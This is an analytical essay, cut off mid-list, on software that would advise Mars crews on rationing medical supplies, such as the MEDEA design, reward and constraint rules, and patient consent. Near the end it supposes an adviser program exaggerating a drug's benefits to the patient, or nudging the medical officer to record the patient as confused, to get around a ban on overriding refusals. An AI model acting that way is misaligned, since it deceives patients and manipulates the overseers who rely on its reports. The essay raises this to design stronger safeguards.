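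The result depends on the kit, however. A kit smaller than the station's might contain only one course of the drug. NASA's page on the IMM also lists the assumption that treatment works. This assumption makes the remaining supplies look more effective than they would be. The harm can also fall on someone with a different illness. After the first-day sepsis, deaths from smoke inhalation rose from about 80 to 300 per 100,000 missions, a larger increase than for sepsis itself.

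Prelich and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of MEDPRAT. Deaths rose by a similar amount in the older version, from 0.61% to 0.97%, but barely rose in the newer one. The newer result offers little reassurance, because it seems doubtful that this version simulated the illness. With unlimited supplies, adding one severe illness should raise the number of medical events per mission by about one. It did in the two older programs, but in the newer one the number did not change.

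These simulated crews never keep supplies in reserve. A patient gets whatever is left, even if a crewmate is likely to need it more next month. If a real crew agreed to keep a reserve of antibiotics, a kit chosen this way might not be the best one for that crew. Planners should therefore choose a rationing rule first, then simulate crews that follow it.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that IMPACT might eventually help the crew medical officer choose an antibiotic during a flight, considering both how well each drug suits the infection and how much of it is left on board. The weights would then affect a particular patient's care. An astronaut with pneumonia might get the second-best drug because keeping the best one for the rest of the crew would prevent more lost workdays later.

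## MEDEA, an onboard adviser designed to follow mission priorities

MEDEA is a design for software that would advise a Mars crew in medical emergencies and base its advice on mission priorities. Juan M. Garcia-Gomez, a biomedical data scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain, posted the design as a paper in 2020 and revised it in 2021. He did not build or test the system for the paper.

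Russell and colleagues also want onboard software to handle emergencies with "priorities decided ahead of time". Their example, the order in which a caregiver checks airway, breathing and circulation, concerns only one patient. MEDEA ranks the vehicle, the crew, the mission and the payload, so it is the more direct attempt to make a medical adviser account for conflicts between patient and mission.

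### The ten principles

Garcia-Gomez sets ten principles for the software. It should:

1. support medical decisions in real time
2. give quantitative advice for the particular patient
3. use data from life support and crew monitoring
4. work without help from Earth
5. keep adapting as the astronauts' bodies and surroundings change
6. optimise decisions according to mission priorities
7. account for the supplies and equipment on board
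8. meet NASA's standard for level of care V, the level for Mars missions
9. meet ethical standards for spaceflight
10. meet ethical standards for artificial intelligence

The eighth is already out of date, since NASA dropped its levels of care the year after the revision.

Under the sixth principle, MEDEA wouldn't necessarily recommend the treatment that is best for the patient alone. It would have to follow the mission priorities in order, as far as the drugs and equipment on board allow, and an alert would warn the crew if its plan departed from those priorities. Garcia-Gomez compares MEDEA with medical software designed for Earth, which can't apply these priorities, and with doctors, who can apply them by ordinary reasoning. On that comparison, MEDEA would be most useful when the crew has no doctor or the doctor is the patient.

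For its ninth principle, the revised paper cites the duties the Institute of Medicine set out in 2014. Most of these fall on NASA before launch or after landing, so an onboard medical program can't carry them out. The 2020 version used mission priorities and available resources as its ethical guide for decisions during the flight. The ninth principle therefore adds little to the sixth when two crewmembers need the same drug. It also gives developers no separate standard for judging whether the priorities are right.

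The tenth principle covers data protection, fairness, interpretability and traceability. Fairness means the software shouldn't reproduce discrimination from its training data. Interpretability means experts can explain its predictions and decisions, and traceability means people can later work out who was responsible for a decision. Fairness in this sense mostly concerns the quality of the predictions, so a program could diagnose everyone on board equally well and still give the pilot the last antibiotics every time.

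### Five predictions about one patient

Suppose that ten months into a Mars mission, an astronaut develops a fever, confusion and falling blood pressure, which are signs of sepsis. MEDEA would draw on three kinds of data: facts such as symptoms and medical history, signals such as a heart tracing, and the medical officer's written or spoken notes. A separate neural network would process each kind. Another network would combine the results and make five predictions:

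- whether the patient's life is in danger (yes or no)
- how long care can wait
- whether the case poses an ethical dilemma for the mission priorities (yes or no)
- how long therapy will last
- which diagnoses fit, in order of likelihood

To rank the diagnoses, MEDEA would find the past cases most similar to this one and count each as a vote for its own diagnosis. The World Health Organization's classification has 71,932 diagnostic codes, but a draft list for Mars missions that Garcia-Gomez cites is far shorter. It recommends planning to treat 135 conditions, another 22 only in some circumstances, and not planning to treat 34. If the top diagnosis were one of those 34, MEDEA might identify the illness correctly but have no treatment to suggest.

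For the astronaut with sepsis, the program would probably predict that the illness is life-threatening and that treatment can wait minutes at most. It would then start an emergency protocol without waiting for mission control. It might also predict that treatment will take two weeks and flag a dilemma, because the ship has little of the right antibiotic.

The five predictions do not include the patient's chance of surviving with or without treatment. This is a serious omission, because a crew deciding whether to use up a drug needs to know how much good it will do. The predicted length of therapy gives some idea of how much treatment will burden the rest of the crew, but not of how likely it is to work.

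### How accurate the predictions might be

Garcia-Gomez included a survey in which three doctors rated 100 medical conditions that might arise in space. Each doctor classed between 14 and 32 of them as sudden threats that needed care within 15 minutes, but all three agreed on only eight.

Some of this disagreement was probably unavoidable, because the doctors were judging conditions in general, and the same condition can be mild in one patient and deadly in another. Three doctors are also too few to show how much the profession disagrees. But urgency is one of the easier things MEDEA would have to predict, and experts would probably disagree at least as much about what counts as an ethical dilemma.

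Better evidence comes from Earth. Garcia-Gomez planned to build on a model that the same research group had developed for emergency phone calls in the Valencia region. Ferri, Sáez and colleagues trained and tested it on 722,270 calls in *Deep ensemble multitask classification of emergency medical call incidents combining multimodal data*. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 0.759 for judging threat to life and 0.592 for judging how long a response could wait. These scores were 12.5 and 17.5 percentage points higher than those of the region's existing protocol.

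The lower score is a concern for a Mars crew, which would use the predicted delay to decide whether to wait for a response from Earth. The Valencian model also had an easier task than MEDEA would, because it only had to choose among no delay, minutes, hours and days, while MEDEA would have to predict the length of time itself.

A model that works in Valencia might do worse in space, where some illnesses are more common and the same illness may cause different symptoms. Little data exists to correct for this. *Artificial intelligence applications in space medicine* (Cheung, De Louche and Komorowski, 2023) notes that only about 600 people had been to space and that much of their medical data is confidential. The review covers many of the illnesses MEDEA would have to handle, but it doesn't discuss MEDEA.

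As a solution, Garcia-Gomez proposes continual learning, which means updating the model as new cases arrive, and calls it the most challenging part of the design. The model would be updated on Earth, so the ship would have to rely on the last version it received whenever the Sun disrupted contact.

The group has since tested continual learning on emergency calls. In *Deep continual multitask out-of-hospital incident severity assessment from changing clinical features*, Ferri, Sáez and colleagues used 1.4 million calls from 2009 to 2019, during which dispatchers' questions changed. Updated models had F1 scores up to 4.4 percentage points higher than fixed models for threat to life and 11 points higher for delay. But they could learn from about 140,000 calls a year on average, while a Mars ship would have perhaps four patients.

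The group's more recent work could help developers notice "silent failures", in which a model becomes unreliable because the patterns it learned have changed, but keeps making predictions without any warning. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) released *dashi*, software that detects changes in medical data and measures their effect on predictions. They tried it on several datasets, including 2.57 million Valencian emergency calls.

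Even on Earth, researchers have mostly tested such models on old records. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found eleven studies of software that recognises or classifies patients from emergency calls. Ten used past calls, and only one was a randomised trial.

### From predictions to a plan

After making its predictions, MEDEA would use a table to match them to one of five types of care for the patient: advanced life support, emergency care, transitional care, ambulatory care or palliative care. A panel of more than 20 physicians and mission designers would agree on the table using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

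Because palliative care is one of the five types, this table could determine whether a patient gets treatment that might save them. The panel might assign palliative care to anyone with a life-threatening illness, a flagged dilemma and more than a month of expected therapy. Such a patient would get comfort care before MEDEA had considered any plan for saving them. The panel would in effect be writing criteria for termination of care, which NASA already requires each programme to have before flight. The table should follow those criteria, and astronauts should help to write it, although the proposed panel doesn't include any.

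If the table assigned the astronaut with sepsis to emergency care, MEDEA would then build a plan by reinforcement learning, a method for optimising a series of decisions against a measure chosen in advance. At each step, the program observes the current state, such as the patient's blood pressure and the number of doses left, and chooses an action, such as giving a drug or running a test. It then receives a reward, a number that represents how good the result was. Over many real or simulated cases, it learns which actions lead to the highest total reward, so it can learn to choose an action with a worse immediate result if that leads to a better one later.

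Researchers have already applied this method to sepsis, to guide the use of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. According to Cheung and colleagues, deaths in past hospital records were lowest among patients whose treatment was close to the program's recommendations. This is encouraging, but those patients may have been less ill in ways the records didn't capture.

A more basic limitation of hospital records is that they can show how an antibiotic affects the patient who takes it, but not how much a saved dose is worth to three crewmates who can't get any more. To account for that, MEDEA would need to be trained on simulated crews whose supplies run down over a whole mission, perhaps like those in NASA's risk models.

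### What the dilemma flag changes

When MEDEA flags a dilemma, the plan can include constraints from the start that account for how long treatment may last. Garcia-Gomez gives no examples, but an obvious one would be a limit on how much of a drug the patient may use.

Suppose the astronaut with sepsis would normally need 14 days of a strong antibiotic. The ship has enough for 20 days, and the crew has agreed to keep enough for 10 in reserve. If nobody considers the reserve until the stock falls to that level, the patient has to stop after 10 days, four days short of a full course. A program given the limit on the first day could look for a plan that uses only 10 days' worth, for example by finishing with a weaker antibiotic that the ship has plenty of. The crew would keep the same reserve either way, but the patient would probably do better with the second plan.

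A false alarm, though, would give the patient a weaker treatment unnecessarily, and if the program missed a dilemma, it might use up supplies without allowing for anyone else's needs. The medical officer should at least be able to see the flag, the constraint it added and the plan MEDEA would have recommended without it.

### Who decides what counts as a dilemma

A neural network learns to recognise dilemmas from labelled past cases, and Garcia-Gomez doesn't specify who would label them. For the Valencian model, Ferri and colleagues based the labels on what happened after each call. A panel of 17 physicians agreed on how to translate diagnoses, procedures and hospital stays into labels for threat to life and acceptable delay. For example, if doctors had to resuscitate a patient, the call was probably urgent.

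Hospital records could not show in the same way whether treating a patient would have posed a dilemma on a spacecraft. The group's later model has no label for dilemmas. It kept the same three labels, for threat to life, delay, and whether the case belonged to the emergency system or primary care.

Experts could label imaginary cases instead, but the right label would depend on more than the patient. A serious infection may pose a dilemma when the ship has one course of antibiotics and eight months to go, but not when it has ten courses left or is a week from landing. If the network received only medical data, its inputs could be the same in all these cases even though the correct answers differed. It would also need data on the remaining stock, the time left and what the rest of the crew might need.

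With that information, developers might not need labelled cases. The software could work out the best plan for the patient, then estimate how much that plan would increase the risk to the rest of the crew. It would flag a dilemma if the increase passed a threshold. The result would be easier to explain than a neural network's output, and the crew could check the numbers.

Someone would still have to choose the threshold, because almost every treatment uses something another crew member might need. In the simulation by Reyes, Kerstman and Lehnhardt, treating severe sepsis on the first day of a Mars mission raised the chance of a later death by about 0.4 percentage points. A threshold of 0.1 points would flag that case, but one of a full point would not.

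### Turning a ranked list into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but the mission priorities are a ranked list. Garcia-Gomez doesn't explain how to convert the ranking into numbers, and the choice of conversion can reverse the advice.

One option is to give each priority a weight, but two sets of weights can preserve the same ranking and still lead to different recommendations. Weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 for the vehicle, crew, mission and payload preserve the order, and so do 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the crew could cancel its landing on Mars so that everyone can help nurse a patient. This would raise the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lower the chance of mission success by 50. With the first set of weights, the patient's gain is worth 10 points (0.1 × 100) and the loss to the mission is worth 5 (0.5 × 10), so the program would recommend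 cancelling. With the second, the gain is worth 0.3 (0.1 × 3) and the loss is worth 1 (0.5 × 2), so it would recommend landing.

Reinforcement learning programs often discount later rewards, partly because this makes the calculations easier. If the program multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each day of delay, a crewmate's death 300 days from now would count only about 5% as much as the patient's death today. The program would nearly always favour the current patient over someone who might need the drug later. Without a discount, the two deaths would count equally. A programmer could choose this setting for technical reasons without realising that it is also an ethical choice.

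The alert that warns of a departure from the priorities might not catch such errors. If it used the same weights and discount as the planner, it wouldn't flag any plan that scored well on them. A useful check would need a separately written standard, such as a rule that no plan may withhold a drug from a patient who is likely to survive with it unless the crew has agreed to it beforehand.

### When both sides count as crew health

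MEDEA's dilemma detector looks for dilemmas "for the mission fundamental priorities". If that means a conflict between two priorities on the list, the detector could miss the hardest cases. For example, if a patient and a crewmate both need the last antibiotics, the conflict falls entirely within the second priority, crew health and safety. MEDEA might then flag no dilemma, add no constraints and plan the patient's treatment as if supplies were plentiful. The alert would not trigger either, because treating the patient serves crew health.

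With a broader definition, the program would detect that the patient's interests and the crewmate's conflict, but it would still need a rule for comparing them. The rule could weigh their risks against each other, always protect one of them before the other, or cap the risk that treating one may impose on the other. Garcia-Gomez allows for a refined version of the priority order, which most needs refining on this point. Without an explicit rule, the choice would depend on how a developer happened to calculate "crew health". If the reward were the crew's average health, the program might let one person die to spare the other three a long illness.

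## A worked example of three ways to encode crew safety

A developer could program software like MEDEA to weigh a patient against three healthy crewmates using one of three obvious rules: a weighted sum, a strict ranking or a risk cap. Each could be described as putting crew safety first, but they can lead to different treatment for the same patient. The invented case below uses numbers simple enough to check by hand.

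### Two courses of antibiotic for four people

A crew of four is far from Earth with two courses of an antibiotic and no way to get more. One member has a severe infection. The patient's chance of survival is 80% if the crew gives them one course (option A), 90% if it gives them both (B) and 40% if it gives them neither (C).

The other three are healthy, but there is a 15% chance that exactly one of them will develop the same kind of infection later, and a 1% chance that exactly two will. A later infection has a 20% chance of killing someone who gets a course and a 60% chance of killing someone who doesn't. For simplicity, nobody who falls ill later gets more than one course.

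If the patient takes one course, one remains. If one other crew member later fell ill, they would get it and have a 0.2 chance of dying. If two fell ill, only one would get it, and the expected deaths would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The expected deaths among the others are therefore 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.038. The same method gives the rest of the table.

| Option | Patient's chance of dying | Expected deaths among the others | Total expected deaths |
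|---|---|---|---|
| A: one course | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.238 |
| B: both courses | 0.10 | 0.102 | 0.202 |
| C: no treatment | 0.60 | 0.034 | 0.634 |

The first course helps the patient a great deal and adds very little risk for the others, because they would need it only if two of them fell ill. The second course helps the patient much less and adds 16 times as much risk for the others.

### Three rules, three answers

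Call the patient's chance of dying P and the expected deaths among the others Q. The rules are:

- Weighted sum: choose the option with the lowest a × P + b × Q, where a and b are the weights.
- Strict ranking, with the others' safety first: choose the option with the lowest Q, and compare P only between options that tie on Q.
- Risk cap: exclude every option that raises Q by more than a fixed amount k above its level with no treatment, then choose the lowest P among those left.

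With equal weights, the weighted sum is just the total number of expected deaths, so the patient gets both courses.

Under the strict ranking, the patient gets neither course, because Q is lowest when the crew saves both. This lowers the patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and avoids 0.004 expected deaths among the rest of the crew.

For the risk cap, let k be 0.05. One course adds 0.004 expected deaths among the others, which is within the cap, but two courses add 0.068, which exceeds it. The patient does better with one course than with none, so the crew gives the patient one.

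All three rules used the same medical estimates, so better medical data alone wouldn't make their recommendations match. An astronaut who knew only that the software "prioritises crew safety" couldn't predict which treatment it would recommend.

### What equal weights get right

Suppose the four astronauts chose a rule before launch, when each was equally likely to become the first patient. Each astronaut's chance of dying would be a quarter of the expected number of deaths. That is about 5.1% if the first patient got both courses, 6.0% with one course and 15.9% with none. Anyone who cared only about their own survival would choose equal weights and strongly object to a strict ranking meant to protect them.

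With weights, the designer must also state a trade-off that other rules can hide. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a loss on another, and considers good trade-offs essential when a decision has several objectives. In the antibiotic case, the ratio b/a is how many times worse the designer considers a healthy crewmate's death than the patient's. Giving both courses is best if the ratio is below about 1.56, giving one is best if it is between about 1.56 and 100, and giving none is best if it is above 100. A designer who wanted to withhold the drug would therefore have to defend treating a healthy crewmate's death as more than 100 times worse than the patient's.

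A ratio a little above one is defensible, because the patient is already ill and the others might object to a rule that lets a sick colleague take the last of the drug to gain ten percentage points. A ratio of two would keep one course for them. But it's hard to say why the ratio should be two rather than 1.5, and here that choice determines whether the patient gets a second course.

The recommendation also depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. With equal weights, giving both courses stops being best once the chance of exactly one later infection exceeds 24%, if the chance of two stays at 1%. If that chance is x, the totals are:

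A: 0.20 + 0.2x + 0.008

B: 0.10 + 0.6x + 0.012

They are equal when 0.4x = 0.096, so x = 0.24. The estimate was 15%, and an error of nine percentage points is plausible, given that NASA's models predicted many more evacuations than happened. A small error about the drug would matter too. If two courses gave the patient an 86% chance of survival instead of 90%, one course would be slightly better overall.

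By the rule's own standard of expected deaths, these errors matter little, because the totals are almost equal near the switching point. If the true chance of one later infection were 30%, giving both courses instead of one would add 0.024 expected deaths. The patient and the crewmates would still care very much which of them bore the risk.

### A strict ranking and very small risks

Strict ranking is much less sensitive to the estimates, but this is mostly a weakness. It requires saving both courses whether the chance of two later infections is 1% or one in a million. If that chance were exactly zero, treating the patient with one course would leave the others no worse off, so the two options would tie and the patient would get the drug. Adding a one-in-a-million risk to the others would therefore lower the patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points.

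A strict ranking is easier to defend when the lower goal is minor. Nobody should have to calculate how many successful experiments would justify a death, and a strict ranking ensures that no number of small benefits can outweigh something vital. A crew can also understand it without knowing any weights. But a rule that ranks three people's safety above a fourth person's life considers that life only when the options are equally safe for the other three.

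*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher Michael Huemer, sets out the general problem of how a theory that gives one thing absolute priority should treat a chance of losing it. The theory could rule out any action that carries such a chance, but that would exclude nearly everything people do. It could apply the priority only when the loss is certain, but then the priority would almost never matter. Or it could set a threshold for the risk, but then two actions might each be acceptable separately while doing both would exceed the threshold.

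Giving the others' safety infinite weight in a weighted sum doesn't help. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but carry different chances of a fatal reaction: 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to pick the safest. The three antibiotic options would also tie, since the others face some risk under each of them.

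Smith would let decision-makers ignore risks that are small enough, an approach he credits to Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). He would judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, instead of how improbable. That test may suit a freak drug reaction better than a second infection on a Mars mission, which would be unlikely but hardly abnormal.

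Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, suggests rounding instead. An agent rounds each option's expected amount of serious wrongdoing to the nearest multiple of some number, then breaks ties by ordinary expected value. If we apply this to expected deaths among the other crew members and round to the nearest 0.05, one course of treatment and no treatment tie at 0.05, so the patient gets one course. If we round to the nearest 0.01, the values are 0.04 and 0.03, so the patient gets no treatment.

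Coarser rounding doesn't always help the patient. To the nearest 0.07, the figure for no treatment (0.034) rounds down to zero and the figure for one course (0.038) rounds up to 0.07, so the crew would again withhold the drug. Barrington lets the rounding unit depend on context and thinks anyone who wants absolute limits has to accept a sharp boundary somewhere. Still, it would be hard to tell a patient that they can't have an antibiotic because of how two such close figures are rounded.

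### Who sets the cap

A risk cap avoids the worst result of the strict ranking, because the patient can receive any treatment that adds little risk to the others. It also sets a limit that the others can check: no treatment decision will add more than 0.05 expected deaths among them. For three people at equal risk, that limit raises each person's chance of dying by at most about 1.7 percentage points.

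The cap of 0.05 is arbitrary, however, and it determines the patient's treatment as much as the weights do. With a cap of 0.07 the patient would get both courses, and with a cap of 0.003 they would get none. Under the original cap, both courses also become acceptable if the estimated chance of one later infection falls from 15% to below 10.5%. Near that threshold, a tiny difference in the estimate can lower the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points.

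Below the cap, the risk to the others doesn't count at all. Suppose a second course of a different drug would raise the patient's chance of survival by only one percentage point but add 0.045 expected deaths among the others. The cap would allow it, even though it would cause more than four times as many expected deaths as it prevented. A better version would also require that an option not increase total expected deaths. In the original case, this condition changes nothing, because giving one course instead of none reduces the total from 0.634 to 0.238.

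As with medical kits, a total can hide an unequal split. All of the 0.05 could fall on one crewmate who is unusually prone to infection. A cap for each person would prevent this, but anyone who saw the calculation would learn something about that person's health.

### If the patient is the only pilot

Now suppose the patient is the only person who can land the ship, and their death would add 0.15 expected deaths among the others. The table below adds this risk to the risk of infection, without correcting for the small chance that both risks would have killed the same person.

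| Option | Patient's chance of dying | Expected deaths among the others | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one course | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.268 |
| B: both courses | 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.217 |
| C: no treatment | 0.60 | 0.124 | 0.724 |

Equal weights still favour both courses. The strict ranking switches from no treatment to one course, because giving the pilot one course is now the safest option for the rest of the crew. Giving both courses would leave the others slightly safer than no treatment would, so the cap now allows it and the pilot gets both.

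The cap's result depends on the baseline for added deaths. If the baseline were the safest option, which is now one course, the second course would add 0.049 expected deaths and only just qualify. If the cap instead limited the others' total expected deaths to 0.05, no option would qualify and the software would need a fallback. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a capped rule that selects the safest option when none meets the safety threshold, which here would give the pilot one course.

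The death of someone other than a pilot can also endanger the rest of the crew. In this example, the strict ranking switches to treatment once the patient's death would add more than 0.01 expected deaths among the others. In a crew of four, nearly anyone's death would probably do that, since each person repairs equipment, nurses the sick or watches for alarms. The strict ranking's original advice therefore depended on the assumption that losing a quarter of the crew would endanger nobody else. NASA would struggle to estimate such an effect to within 0.01, so the patient's treatment could depend on a number that is mostly guesswork.

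Even if software can estimate a person's usefulness, whether that usefulness should count is a separate question. Hospitals faced this question when planning for ventilator shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's triage protocol gave frontline health workers priority because they could help others, but New York's didn't. According to *Leaving No Ethical Value Behind* (Sonmez, Ünver and Yenmez, 2020), New York's planners feared that such priority could leave no ventilators for anyone else.

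There was also a conflict of interest. Hastings Bioethics Forum's *Prioritize Health Care Workers for Ventilators?* points out that the workers who would get priority belonged to the institutions that wrote and applied the policies. On a spacecraft, the commander or pilot might similarly help set the rule. The article notes that most such policies used a worker's status only as a tie-breaker, but a tie-breaker would not help a single patient competing with possible future ones.

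*In Defense of Instrumental Value* (2021), a reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, challenges people who accept priority for health workers in some cases but not others. The article it responds to argued that giving health workers priority for ventilators fails to value lives equally, but also said that they should have enough protective equipment and might justifiably get priority for some resources. The reply argues that anyone who thinks ventilator priority treats lives as unequal needs to explain why priority for other scarce supplies doesn't.

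On a spacecraft, the software should count a patient's usefulness to the extent that it changes other people's chances of survival. Leaving it out would misstate the risk to the other three crew members, so it wouldn't treat everyone equally. A strict ranking that ignored the patient's role as pilot would recommend no treatment and nearly double the expected deaths among the crewmates it was meant to protect, from 0.068 to 0.124.

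But usefulness in this sense is narrow. A geologist would gain no advantage from the value of their research, and the pilot would lose theirs after the ship's final landing. Teaching a second crewmember to land would reduce the pilot's advantage and make everyone safer, whether or not anyone fell ill.

### From one decision to a whole mission

The crew in the example makes a single choice. Over a mission, each dose leaves less for later patients, so software would have to plan many decisions together. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the situations each action could lead to. A plan that gives an action for every situation is called a policy.

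Adding a cap turns this into a constrained Markov decision process. The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In symbols, the task is to choose the policy that gives:

the highest E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ k

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, r is the reward at each step (such as patients' survival), c is the cost (such as added deaths among the others), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Recent work, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), still starts from this form.

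*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that a cap on an average doesn't forbid individual violations. In the original antibiotic case, with a cap of 0.05, the best policy would be a lottery that gives the patient both courses with a probability of about 72% and one course otherwise. The average added risk would be exactly 0.05, and the patient's chance of survival would rise from 80% to about 87%.

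A theorem of Altman's, which *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies to drug trials, shows that an optimal policy needs no more random choices than there are caps, but most patients would object to even one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) warns that random choices are hard to explain and make it difficult to hold anyone accountable. It also shows that for large problems, even finding out whether any non-random policy meets the constraints can be extremely slow.

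An average cap can also penalise a patient for something that never happened. Haviv gave an example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) explains it in detail. In the example, a process is equally likely to take either of two branches. On the unlucky branch, it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever anyone does. On the lucky branch, a decision-maker can earn $10 per step, or $20 per step by accepting bad states 10% of the time.

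The $20 option breaks the 12.5% cap on bad states because its average over both branches is 15%, although it looks acceptable when considered alone. The decision-maker must therefore take the $10 option even after the process has avoided the unlucky branch. Chong and colleagues interpret the cap as a budget, in which the unlucky branch has already used part of the allowance and left only 5% for the lucky one. On a Mars ship, a patient might be denied a second course of treatment because the plan had allowed for an emergency that the crew knew it had already escaped.

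One remedy is to apply the cap at every later point as well as at the start. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that some best policy then makes no random choices. In the antibiotic case, the lottery would disappear, because any draw that led to giving both courses would break the cap.

However, checking each decision separately can let too much risk build up. Two treatments that each added 0.03 expected deaths would both pass a cap of 0.05, but together they would add 0.06, which is Huemer's objection to thresholds. A mission would probably need a cap on each decision and another on the total, and the crew would need to see how much of the total cap was left.

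Strict ranking can also be applied to sequences of decisions through lexicographic reinforcement learning, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied in 1998. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extended it to modern algorithms. The program first keeps every policy whose score on the top goal is within a tolerance ε of the best possible score. Among those, it keeps the policies within a tolerance of the best score on the next goal, and so on down the list.

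The tolerance can turn a strict ranking into a risk cap. With a tolerance of zero, the patient in the original case gets nothing. With 0.05 they get one course, as under the cap, and with 0.07 they get both courses. The tolerance, like a discount on later rewards, can look like a purely technical setting because it helps training settle on an answer.

More recent methods also blur the difference. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a program on recorded data, which suits medicine because nobody should experiment on patients to find out what is unsafe. The program first learns to minimise safety costs, then to earn as much reward as possible while keeping those costs under a limit. This second stage is a risk cap, despite the word "lexicographic" in the paper's subtitle. The paper tests the method on robot and driving tasks.

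Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep closer to a real ranking in *LPPG-RL*. Each time their program adjusts its policy, it looks for a change that improves a lower goal without making any higher goal worse, at least approximately. They tested it in a simple two-dimensional navigation task. They object to imitating priorities with extreme weights because this doesn't guarantee that the higher goals stay protected. In the antibiotic case, for example, a weight ratio of just over 100 reproduces the strict ranking, but if one course added only 0.0001 expected deaths among the others, the ratio would have to exceed 4,000.

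Such methods are still developing. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier approaches lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached their goal. Skalse and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge on the right policy under certain conditions, but the algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning, so training would have to finish in simulation before the program advised a crew.

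Garcia-Gomez left MEDEA's reward unspecified, and Skalse and Abate's main result limits which rules that reward could encode. They prove that if a single reward number per step reproduces the way a rule ranks all possible policies, then some weighted sum does too. Except in trivial cases, neither a strict ranking of goals nor a risk cap can be reduced to one reward. A developer could still find a reward that makes one particular policy rank best, but the program might then rank the other policies wrongly. This matters because the program rarely finds the best policy in complicated problems. To follow a ranked list of goals, MEDEA would probably need an algorithm that keeps them separate.

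### When the patient refuses

None of the three rules includes the patient's consent. Suppose the patient in the original case understands the situation and refuses the antibiotic. Forcing both courses on them would cut total expected deaths from 0.634 to 0.202, so equal weights would favour it. If the patient were the pilot, the strict ranking would favour forcing one course on them to protect the others. A competent patient's right to refuse therefore has to come from a separate prohibition on forced treatment.

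A penalty for overriding a refusal wouldn't reliably prevent the program from doing so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that loses 100 points for a collision but may still crash if the expected gain elsewhere is larger. In the antibiotic case, forced treatment would save 0.432 expected lives, so the program would still override the refusal if the penalty were worth less than that.

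Ranking refusals strictly above every other goal protects them more strongly, but not completely. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), one version of the program minimises the expected number of rule violations first and maximises reward last. If developers applied this approach to consent over a whole mission, the program might treat one astronaut by force now to avoid forcing treatment on two others later.

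A more reliable method is action masking, which removes forbidden actions before the program compares the rest. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reviews it alongside other ways of enforcing safety while a program keeps learning. If the patient refused all antibiotics, the only option left would be no treatment. If they refused only the second course, perhaps to save it for the rest of the crew, the program could still recommend the first.

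The prohibition may harm the rest of the crew as well as the pilot. If the pilot refuses treatment, expected deaths among the others are 0.124, compared with 0.068 if the pilot has one course. Anyone who thinks consequences should always decide will find this hard to accept. Barrington's best argument for absolute limits is that when a program's calculations favor doing something terrible, a mistake is more likely than a rare exception. If an onboard adviser recommended sedating and treating an unwilling astronaut, the crew would have good reason to doubt its estimate of how the astronaut's death would affect everyone else.

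The program would also have to account for whether the patient was competent to refuse treatment, because sepsis can cause confusion. This raises Huemer's problem with small probabilities again. If any chance of competence blocked treatment, delirious patients might die of infections they would have wanted treated, but a ban that required certainty would never apply. It would be better for the medical officer to examine the patient, with advice from Earth if there is time, and record a judgment that the program treats as fixed.

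Barrington also warns that a badly worded prohibition leaves loopholes. A program barred from overriding a refusal might exaggerate the drug's benefits until the patient agrees, or nudge the medical officer towards recording that the patient is confused. The prohibition would have to cover misleading the patient or the medical officer.

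## Triage software on Earth that follows stated values

MEDEA has no test results, so the best evidence on software that makes such choices comes from two projects on Earth. In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, aims to build software that chooses as a particular medic would when there are too many casualties to treat at once. METHAD, developed at the Technical University of Munich, advises on ethical dilemmas in hospitals.

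### Whether medics trust software that shares their values

DARPA (2022) launched In the Moment to measure how closely algorithms match the decisions of trusted people. It concentrates on what DARPA (2023) calls difficult decisions, in which experts disagree and no answer is correct. If two good medics would treat different casualties first, researchers can still score an algorithm by how closely its choices match those of one of the medics.

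The programme's evaluation team did this with 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes that they measured in each person:

- Merit focus: how far the person favours patients who weren't to blame for what happened.
- Affiliation focus: how far they favour members of their own unit.
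- Personal safety: how far they put their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay: whether they would look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have.

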